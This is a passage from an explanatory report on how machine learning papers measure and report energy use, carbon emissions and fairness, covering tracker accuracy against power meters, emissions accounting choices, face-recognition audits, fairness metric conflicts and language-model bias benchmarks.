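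This dependence on location, which led Schwartz and colleagues to reject carbon as a measure, can badly distort comparisons between models. Patterson and colleagues report that training GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, emitted about 14 times less than training OpenAI's GPT-3, although GLaM scored higher. Training GLaM took 2.8 times less energy. The remaining factor of five came from cleaner electricity at Google's data centre in Oklahoma, and training GPT-3 there would have cut its emissions by the same factor. If a paper reports kilowatt-hours as well as CO2e, readers can recalculate the emissions for any grid.

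Average power is the hardest input to the formula to obtain. The logs record the hours and the number of chips, and many data centre operators publish their PUE. Power depends on what the chips are doing, and FLOPs are a poor guide to both power and speed because they leave out memory access. According to Patterson and colleagues, one access to main memory uses about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

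### Calculators and trackers

Researchers without a power meter can estimate energy use and emissions with online calculators such as ML CO2 Impact (also called the ML Emissions Calculator) and Green Algorithms. These ask for the type of chip, how long it ran and where. They use the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat its cooling system is built to remove, as a stand-in for its maximum power draw.

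Trackers are Python libraries that run alongside the experiment and read the sensors inside the chips. They read Nvidia GPUs through Nvidia's management library, NVML, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on it, and Intel processors through an interface called RAPL. Every ten or fifteen seconds the tracker reads the power, multiplies it by the time since the last reading and adds the resulting energy to a running total. Henderson and colleagues released experiment-impact-tracker with their 2020 paper. Carbontracker, by Anthony and colleagues, came out the same year, and CodeCarbon has since become the most widely used of the three.

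Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared seven tools and documented what each did by default. The table shows the defaults for five of them as of 2023.

| Tool | GPU power | Processor (CPU) power | Default PUE | Default g CO2e per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | TDP | Ignored | None | User must supply it outside the cloud |
| Green Algorithms | TDP × utilization (100% if unknown) | TDP × utilization (100% if unknown) | 1.67 | 475 |
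| experiment-impact-tracker | Sensor, scaled to the program's share | Sensor, scaled to the program's share | 1.58 | 301 |
| Carbontracker | Sensor, whole machine | Sensor, whole machine | 1.55 | 475 |
| CodeCarbon | Sensor, whole machine | Sensor, or half of TDP | None outside the cloud | 475 |

These defaults can change the emissions estimate more than the measurement does. Suppose three tools each gave 230 kWh for the example run on the team's own server, but had no location for the server. CodeCarbon would apply no PUE, multiply by 475 grams per kWh and report about 110 kg. Experiment-impact-tracker would add 58% for the data centre, multiply by 301 grams per kWh and also report about 110 kg, but only by coincidence. Green Algorithms would report 183 kg. A paper that says it used CodeCarbon therefore doesn't tell the reader enough unless it also gives the energy, the PUE and the carbon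 intensity.

The trackers also need access that many researchers lack. Reading RAPL usually requires an administrator's permission, which users of shared clusters seldom have. Without that permission, Carbontracker leaves out the energy used by the processor and memory. CodeCarbon looks up the processor's TDP and, as *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) explains, assumes the chip runs at 50% of it. If CodeCarbon doesn't recognize the processor, it assumes a TDP of 85 watts. On a rented virtual machine, the operating system may report the wrong processor.

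Tracking uses little extra electricity. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues ran the same training job with and without each of five trackers, and four of the trackers added between 0 and 1.6% to the electricity use. They also found that every epoch (one pass through the training data) used about the same energy, so a researcher can measure a few epochs and estimate the total. Carbontracker has this feature built in, and *Small is Sufficient* (2025) describes Carbontracker as a tool for predicting the footprint of training.

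### Checks against physical meters

Every tracker in the table depends on the power sensor in the GPU. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They checked the cards in their own laboratory with a meter wired between the power supply and the GPU. Under a steady load, the sensor's error was usually within 5%, or 35 watts for a GPU drawing 700 watts, whereas Nvidia specifies 5 watts. The error was nearly constant for any one card but differed between cards, even of the same model. Two programs are therefore easier to compare when both are measured on the same GPU.

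The timing of a GPU's power readings is a bigger problem than their accuracy at a steady load. The A100's sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so it misses three quarters of the run. The H100 has the same gap when the user requests its "instant" reading. The resulting error is small for a long training run with an even load, but the energy figure for a short job can be badly wrong. When Yang and colleagues ran nine programs once each and used the readings without correction, the energy figures were off by 39% on average and by as much as 70%.

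They reduced the average error to 5% by running each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserting short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the program, discarding the readings from the start and repeating the whole trial four times. Of seven earlier studies that relied on these readings, including the one by Henderson and colleagues, five gave no details of their method.

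Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained hundreds of small image models on a server with four H100 GPUs and compared the figures from nvidia-smi and NVML with those from a calibrated meter. Both tools read the same sensor, but nvidia-smi often returned too few readings. Epochs lasted about 12 seconds on average and should have produced over a hundred readings, but nvidia-smi returned ten or fewer in 39% of them. Its figures correlated poorly with the meter's for single epochs (0.64) but well for complete runs (0.99). Reading the sensor directly through NVML gave a correlation of 0.99 for single epochs too.

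CodeCarbon's total for the server was only 10.3% too low because two larger errors largely cancelled out. CodeCarbon adds 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, which came to 750 watts for this server's 2,000 gigabytes, but the memory drew only 12 watts. CodeCarbon also leaves out the parts of the server that no sensor covers, which drew 783 watts even when the machine was idle. If the same server had 500 gigabytes of memory, CodeCarbon would add only about 190 watts for it, and the shortfall in its total would grow by more than 500 watts. Kocher and colleagues propose measuring the unmeasured power once, with the monitoring chip that most modern servers contain, and adding it to the total. Combined with a rough estimate of the load, this correction reduced the largest error to 6.6%.

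Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared estimates of energy use with readings from a household energy meter that costs less than ten euros, recorded by a camera pointed at its display. The meter sat between the wall socket and a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU, which ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the measured consumption but were consistently 20 to 30% too low. The fixed-power method used by online calculators had errors ranging from −40% to +40%. It assumed 300 watts for every model, which was too much for the small ones and far too little for the largest, which drew 534 watts. When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the processor instead of the GPU, nearly all the errors were more than ten times as large.

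Bouza Heguerte and colleagues used meters on three machines to measure the energy use of two training jobs, one lasting a minute and the other one to two hours. CodeCarbon, set to cover the whole machine, reported 80 to 102% of the metered energy. Carbontracker reported 64 to 90%, and experiment-impact-tracker 13 to 89%, although the latter is designed to count only the program's own share and so should report less. On a server with eight GPUs, ML CO2 Impact estimated 4.8 kWh for a job that used 2.1 kWh, because it assumed that the GPUs were fully busy when their utilization was 14%.

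Chiu's *Position*, a proposal at the ICML 2026 conference for papers to report five standard carbon metrics, describes the available tools as "within 20–30% of ground truth" and gives CodeCarbon's accuracy as ±20%. The slides cite no source for either number. The 20–30% range is about right for CodeCarbon on a machine with a busy GPU, but not for online calculators, jobs that run only on the processor or very short jobs. The plus-or-minus sign is misleading because CodeCarbon's estimates were too low in nearly every comparison with a meter, and errors in one direction don't average out over many experiments.

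The 20 to 30% refers to the electricity the computer draws from the wall. On a team's own server, CodeCarbon also leaves out the building's cooling. If it underestimated the computer's electricity use by 25% on the example run, it would report 173 kWh, while the data centre used 276 kWh.

CodeCarbon's underestimates can distort comparisons between methods that use similar amounts of energy, because the size of the error varies. If two methods use the same energy but CodeCarbon reads one 20% low and the other 30% low, the second will appear to use 12.5% less energy. Authors often argue that a steady underestimate doesn't affect comparisons. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026), for example, calls the 20 to 30% underestimate a consistent deviation that leaves its ranking of methods intact. That is reasonable when one method uses several times as much energy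 as another.

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues published data that show such a distortion, although they were studying something else. They trained an image-cleaning network with batches of 32, 64 and 128 images. CodeCarbon reported almost the same energy use for the smallest and largest batches, 252 and 246 watt-hours, but the meter recorded 391 and 320, which is 22% more for the smallest batch. Training with the smallest batch also took two and a half times as long, and throughout that time the server drew power that CodeCarbon didn't measure. These were single runs, but the cause is general, and it makes slow methods look more efficient than they are.

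### What to count

Even with an accurate meter, researchers must decide how much of the electricity to attribute to the experiment. The eight-GPU server that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues used drew about 745 watts when idle. It used 280 watt-hours during ten epochs of training, and would have used 204 in the same time if left idle. The energy attributed to training is therefore either 280 watt-hours or 76, depending on whether researchers subtract the idle draw.

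*Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) subtracts the idle power draw to isolate the energy of generating images. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) uses CodeCarbon's "process" setting, which counts only the power attributable to the program. Both methods are suitable for measuring how much extra energy a program needs. They are less suitable for measuring an experiment's footprint, because the machines have to be on for anyone to run experiments, and if every paper subtracts the idle draw, nobody reports it.

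The best-known example of a wider count is the study of BLOOM by Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat. They estimated that the final training run emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2e, counting only the electricity used by the computation itself. Including the equipment's idle power and the emissions from manufacturing it raised the estimate to 50.5 tonnes. Wilson and colleagues cite the study's estimate of another 3.3 tonnes for data processing, testing and similar work elsewhere in the project. They give this as 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 66 tonnes. Chiu's chart of training footprints shows BLOOM at 25 tonnes, close to the narrowest count.

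Emissions from making the hardware are called embodied emissions, and those from running it operational emissions. Analysts usually assign each project a share of the embodied emissions based on how much of the hardware's working life it used. Suppose making the example team's server emitted 1.5 tonnes and the server will run for four years, or about 35,000 hours. The 72-hour run's share is then about 3 kg. That adds 30% to the Swedish figure of 10 kg but under 3% to the 123 kg at the world average, so embodied emissions matter most where the electricity is clean. None of the seven tools that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues reviewed includes them. Patterson and colleagues also leave them out, though they suspect that manufacturing computing equipment of all kinds, including phones and PCs, is a bigger climate problem than running it.

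Companies can also choose between two ways of counting the emissions from the same electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the computers are. Market-based accounting uses the company's electricity contracts, so a company that buys enough renewable power to cover its yearly consumption can report zero emissions. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives both figures. For training the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, it lists 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent under location-based accounting and zero under market-based accounting.

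Patterson and colleagues use location-based figures, which they call gross emissions, and mention separately that Google's purchases reduce them to zero. They note that Google and Facebook match their total annual energy use with renewable energy, but that the new renewable supply isn't necessarily in the same place as the data centre. The example run in Denmark would draw the same power from the same plants whether or not its owner had a contract with a wind farm elsewhere. The location-based figure is therefore more useful for comparing experiments. The market-based figure reflects a company's purchasing, and paying for new wind and solar plants does have value, but the figure can't be used to tell an efficient model from a wasteful one.

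A carbon figure doesn't cover water use. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and power stations use water too, so researchers calculate water use by multiplying the energy by the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. Replacing electric cooling with evaporation can lower the PUE and the emissions but raises the water use, which a paper that reports only CO2e would leave out. A life cycle assessment covers water, land use and toxic pollution along with carbon, from the mining of raw materials to disposal. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, note that such an assessment needs far more data and that its results depend heavily on what the analyst includes.

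Most of these tools and studies focus on training, although Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may account for more than 90% of the computing that language models need over their lifetime. Emissions from inference are usually reported per request, which is the energy used in a given period multiplied by the carbon intensity and divided by the number of requests. The result depends on how many requests the server handles at once, how long the answers are and how fast users expect them. The same factors affect the few per-prompt figures that companies have published.

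Some analysts add a share of the training emissions to each request, so the result depends on a forecast of how many requests the model will serve. BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes of training emissions come to about 25 grams per request over a million requests, and 0.025 grams over a billion.

### The architecture-search estimate

The best-known estimate of a machine learning experiment's emissions was wrong by a factor of 88, and the reasons for the error make up much of the case for having authors report their own energy use. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wanted to include neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of model designs to find a good one, in their emissions estimates. Google had used it to find the Evolved Transformer, a design for translating text, but the company's paper reported neither energy use nor emissions. Strubell's team used the details the paper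 did give to estimate emissions of 284 tonnes of CO2e, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. Journalists and researchers repeated the comparison widely, and more than 1,000 papers have cited the study on the emissions of machine learning.

Patterson and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, later published the company's own figure of 3.2 tonnes. They give two reasons for the gap. Strubell's team had assumed an older type of GPU in a data centre with average efficiency and electricity of average carbon intensity, but Google had used its own chips in its own data centre, which accounts for a factor of about five. The team had also assumed that the search trained each candidate design at full size, but Google had screened the candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. This made the team's estimate of the computation 18.7 times too high. Patterson and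 colleagues concede that the original Google paper described this step "subtly".

Clean electricity accounts for almost none of the correction. Google reports that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, or 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which matches the 2020 average for data centres. The factor of five therefore came mainly from the chips and the building. Google is the only source for the search's energy and emissions figures, and nobody outside the company can check how many chips the search used or how much power they drew.

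Some later papers made a larger mistake than Strubell's. They took the emissions of the search, which Google ran once, for those of training the model it found. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training this model took 120 hours on a Google chip, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg of CO2e, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes estimated for the search. By their account, using the search's design to train one large model, Meena, also saved 15 times the energy that the search had used.

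Their 2022 paper generalized from this episode, warning that outside estimates of emissions have been off by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The evidence doesn't support so general a warning, because both ends of the range come mainly from the Evolved Transformer, with the factor of 88 at the bottom and the confusion between search and training at the top. After-the-fact estimates usually have much smaller errors. A wrong guess at the PUE or the chip's power typically changes the result by tens of percent, and a wrong guess at the grid by a factor of several. Only a misunderstanding about what the researchers ran produces an error of a factor of 100 or more. A precise power meter would not have prevented that misunderstanding, but a sentence in the original paper giving the 7.5 megawatt-hours would have.

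Although their estimates differed by a factor of 88, the two sides made similar recommendations about reporting. Strubell's team had asked authors to publish training time and how sensitive their results were to hyperparameters. An earlier report by the Google team, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), recommended that papers state energy use, CO2e, training time and the number of processors, and that conferences reward efficiency gains. The 2022 paper called the outsiders' mistakes understandable, given how little information they had, and said that authors should do the calculation themselves because others can't do it reliably afterwards.

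They differ more over what the numbers would show. Google's team expected training emissions to level off and then shrink if the whole field adopted good practices. Strubell has since moved towards a wider count. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026), which Strubell co-wrote, argues that measuring a single training run or prediction is no longer enough, and that the field needs life cycle assessments of its models. This makes sense for large developers, who have the data, but would be out of proportion for a student with one GPU. The student could instead report kilowatt-hours, location and what the total includes, which would serve readers nearly as well.

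If a paper doesn't publish the figures, the remaining option is to ask its authors. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, sampled 500 papers from 2012 to 2021 on five tasks, including image classification and translation, and asked the first author of each for the hardware, training time and location. They used the replies to estimate the emissions of 95 models, based on each chip's TDP and the yearly average carbon intensity of the local grid.

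The models' energy use ranged from about 10 kWh to more than 10,000 kWh. Training time explained most of this variation, since the chips' rated power ranged only from 180 to 300 watts. Emissions also depended on the grid. Coal was the main source of electricity for 38 of the models, and only 22 ran mainly on hydroelectric or nuclear power. A 40% error from using rated power would hardly matter when energy use varies a thousandfold, so the method is good enough for a broad comparison, but not for ranking two models with similar energy use.

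Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia concluded that the field has no single accepted way of estimating its emissions, and proposed a central repository where authors would report them. Their survey, which asked for information after publication, obtained the three facts needed to calculate emissions for only 77 of the 500 papers (15.4%), and those papers may not be typical of the rest.

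## What does a paper report when it reports fairness?

A paper can report energy use or parameter count as one number, but fairness concerns differences between people, so authors first need a disaggregated evaluation, with separate results for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares this practice to clinical trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate results by race, gender and age.

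### Results by group

Suppose a test set has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and a model is right for 92% of A and 72% of B. Its overall accuracy is 88%, and the gap between the groups is 20 points.

Group B's figure is less certain than group A's because it rests on fewer people. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of people)

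The formula gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for group B and 1.9 for group A, so chance can't explain a gap of 20 points. If the test set had only 25 people from group B and the model got 18 right, its accuracy would still be 72%, but the margin would be about 18 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 90%. A subgroup result therefore needs its sample size next to it. The formula also assumes that the test set is a random sample of the people the system will be used on, which is rarely true.

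Measuring a gap between groups doesn't identify its cause, although a careful study design can narrow it down. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of five commercial speech-recognition systems that made far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. The researchers had both groups say the same words, so they could be fairly sure that the gap came from how the systems processed sound and not from how they predicted word order.

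### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known disaggregated evaluation is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017 it tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were little use for comparing groups. In a US government benchmark of 500 people, 79.6% had lighter skin and only 22 were darker-skinned women.

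Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program labelled wrongly.

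| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Splitting the results only by gender or only by skin type would have understated the problem. Face++ was wrong for 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but for 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

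The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of comparable quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program made no mistakes except on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it labelled as men. The check is convincing for darker-skinned women but weaker for some other groups, since the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also had to use the programs' two labels, male and female, and they inferred each politician's gender from name, title and appearance.

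When the test was repeated in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had nearly closed their gaps in gender labelling, to half a point or less, while Clarifai still had a gap of 19.1 points. Large gaps remained on other face-analysis tasks, which suggests that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test.

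Gender labelling is also less consequential than face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken matches as of March 2026. Face recognition can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive), and the two errors have different causes. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting, for example, can underexpose dark skin. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the training data had too few people from some groups.

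Algorithms also differ widely. In a study of searches through a large database, NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic gaps persist in the latest results.

A British test shows how much the reported gap can depend on a single setting. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software British police use to search for a face in a national database. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold so that it returns only matches scoring at least that high. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people not in the database wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of cases for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The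 rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Reporting only the false positives at that threshold would have made the system look perfectly fair.

The choice of threshold mattered to the police. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office replied that trained staff check every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

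A paper that reports "no significant variation" should also give the numbers behind it. A difference can fail a significance test because it is small or because the test had too few people to detect it. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people missing from the database, but these used about ten photographs from each of 401 volunteers, and the 9.9% figure comes from only 60 Black women. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary of a later test by the same laboratory, reports that differences were not significant at two thresholds, 55 and 63. It gives no rates for the separate groups, so a reader can't tell how large the differences were. It also doesn't report whether differences were significant at 50, the third threshold tested.

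### Fairness metrics and why they conflict

A paper can compare a model's accuracy between groups, or it can use fairness metrics, which compare particular kinds of decision or error. The main fairness metrics became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

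*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right. The definitions use four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags as high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR.

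Demographic parity difference = share of group A flagged − share of group B flagged

Equal opportunity difference = TPR of group A − TPR of group B

Equalised odds difference = the larger of the gap in TPR and the gap in FPR

Calibration by group = among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in each group

Some software averages the two gaps in equalised odds instead of taking the larger one, so a paper should report which method it used. Calibration uses the whole range of scores. Its counterpart for a yes-or-no flag is predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups. Northpointe relied on predictive parity.

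Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
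| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The equal opportunity difference and the gap in PPV are both zero, but the equalised odds difference is 15 points and the demographic parity difference is 30 points. A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

Chouldechova's identity shows that this is a matter of arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one for every four correct flags when the PPV is 0.8. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, this rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 at a base rate of 0.2.

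If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value for both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except in special cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widens the ratio. Critics said that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

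The designer can instead give up equal precision across the groups. If the tool still flagged 160 of group B's reoffenders but also flagged 160 of its non-reoffenders, group B's false positive rate would rise to 20%, and both error rates would match group A's. But only half of the people flagged in group B would reoffend, so a judge would have to interpret the flag differently for each group.

The appropriate metric depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova works through a policy that gives a longer sentence to anyone rated high-risk. The difference in average sentence between the groups is the gap between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in the share flagged. If the sentences are one and three years, non-reoffenders in group A would serve an average of 0.3 years more than those in group B (2 years × the 0.15 gap in false positive rates), so the false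 positive rate is the relevant metric here. Elsewhere, officials use risk scores to decide who gets support. A reoffender whom the tool misses loses that help, so equal opportunity is more relevant. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

All metrics that compare predictions with outcomes depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. If police catch one group more often for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate will be too high, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the distorted record.

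A paper should therefore say which metric it used and why, and give the formula, since even careful authors can mix up the names. *Gender Shades* defines its error rate as 1 − PPV (positive predictive value), but its numbers don't fit that definition. Face++ recognized 65.5% of the 271 darker-skinned women as women and misclassified 0.7% of the 318 darker-skinned men as women. About 99% of the darker faces it labelled female were therefore women, which is the PPV. The study's table lists 98.8% as the true positive rate and 65.5% as the PPV, so the two labels appear to be swapped. The finding stands, because the published error rates are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong.

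### Bias tests for language models

A language model mostly writes text, so there is often no flag or decision to compare across groups. Researchers have instead built tests meant to bring out stereotypes. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare how probable the model finds different sentences. For example, CrowS-Pairs compares the probability of a statement about alcoholics living in trailer parks with that of the same statement about alcoholics living in mansions. Such a pair, identical except for the words that identify a group, is called a counterfactual prompt, and any difference in the output must come from those words. WinoBias uses sentences about a physician who hired a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed, and tests whether the model identifies whom the pronoun refers to equally well in both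 cases.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, is especially popular. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists study after study that relies on it, including versions adapted for Chinese and Korean. As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes it, BBQ has 58,492 questions covering nine characteristics, such as gender and age, and two combinations of them. A question might mention a boy and a girl in a maths class and ask which of them is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version the text gives no evidence and the right answer is "unknown". In the disambiguated version the text contains the answer. The benchmark yields an accuracy and a bias score for each version. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formulas for the bias scores:

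Disambiguated score = 100 × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × the same expression, counted on the ambiguous questions

Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means that the model leans neither towards nor against the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 40 of the other 50. Its score is 60 before scaling, and multiplying by the error rate of 0.05 reduces it to 3. That looks negligible, although four out of five of the model's guesses followed the stereotype. A model that picked answers at random would also score about zero, because its guesses would split evenly between following and opposing the stereotype. A bias score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

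However, accuracy on BBQ may reflect how well a model reads as well as how biased it is. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should produce similar rankings, but the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This makes sense, because a model needs to read carefully to notice whether the text contains the answer. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a company can report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reading.

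One weakness of the comparison, which they acknowledge, is that nobody has validated the other bias benchmarks either. Rankings on safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly with one another. Bias may cover several unrelated things, and BBQ accuracy could be measuring one of them. Even so, a single bias benchmark can't represent the others.

Lum and colleagues tested whether short bias benchmarks predict how models behave in ordinary use. They compared seven models on three short tests of whether a model associates occupations with a gender, and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product and writing exercises for learners of English. The model that scored as least biased on the short tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks were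 also largely uncorrelated with one another, which suggests that a better general test would not solve the problem. The study covered only one type of bias and seven models, so it can't show that no short test is useful, but people who use these tests now need to show that they predict behaviour in ordinary use.

Later papers give other reasons to be cautious about fairness scores. *StereoTales* (2026) found substantial bias in open-ended writing, even though models score almost perfectly on traditional fairness benchmarks, and warns that controlling bias in one language protects less than it might seem to. *AfriStereo* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks concentrate on stereotypes from Western societies, so a good score may not reflect how a model treats Africans. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that scores shifted when the surrounding context changed but the stereotypes stayed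 the same. It describes such a test as a screening tool that can't replace studying real-world effects.

Scores also vary between runs. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) notes that the original BBQ study and its versions in other languages gave each model every question only once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Its own Filipino version averages 50 runs. To score longer texts, researchers often use a second language model, but *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) cautions that this second model may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect.

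Papers also disagree about whether a fair model should treat groups alike. Most of these tests reward identical treatment, but Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the right answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions, some about facts and some about values, and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at recognizing these differences. Testing with *Contextual StereoSet* or BBQ would not reveal this problem.

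*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) accepts that models do badly on these questions but suggests that they have the ability and fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. Its method has a model identify the relevant differences before deciding, which did significantly better than asking in one step across four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, a fairness score depends partly on how the question is asked, so a paper needs to include its prompts along with the score.

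### Missing data, choice of groups and selective reporting

Many researchers who want to report results by group lack the data to do so. Most datasets don't record race or gender, and the law may restrict collecting them. The EU's GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Barocas and colleagues also mention extensive litigation over biometric data under an Illinois law. Some people may not want this data collected even for a fairness test, since a database that lists their group can harm them.

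Researchers can guess the missing labels from names or photographs, but this imposes labels on people, and wrong guesses hide part of the gap. In the example of 800 and 200 people, if one label in ten were wrong at random, the measured accuracy would be about 91% for group A and 78% for group B, a gap of 13 points instead of 20. A paper that infers labels should report the method and its error rate.

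Researchers can instead recruit volunteers, who can consent to the use of their pictures and state their own ethnicity, as the 401 people in the British police test did. However, those volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from a police youth organization, and their photographs were generally good, whereas police searches also use poor ones. Barocas and colleagues recommend weighing laboratory tests against tests where the system is in use, which are more realistic but cost more and often need the developer's cooperation.

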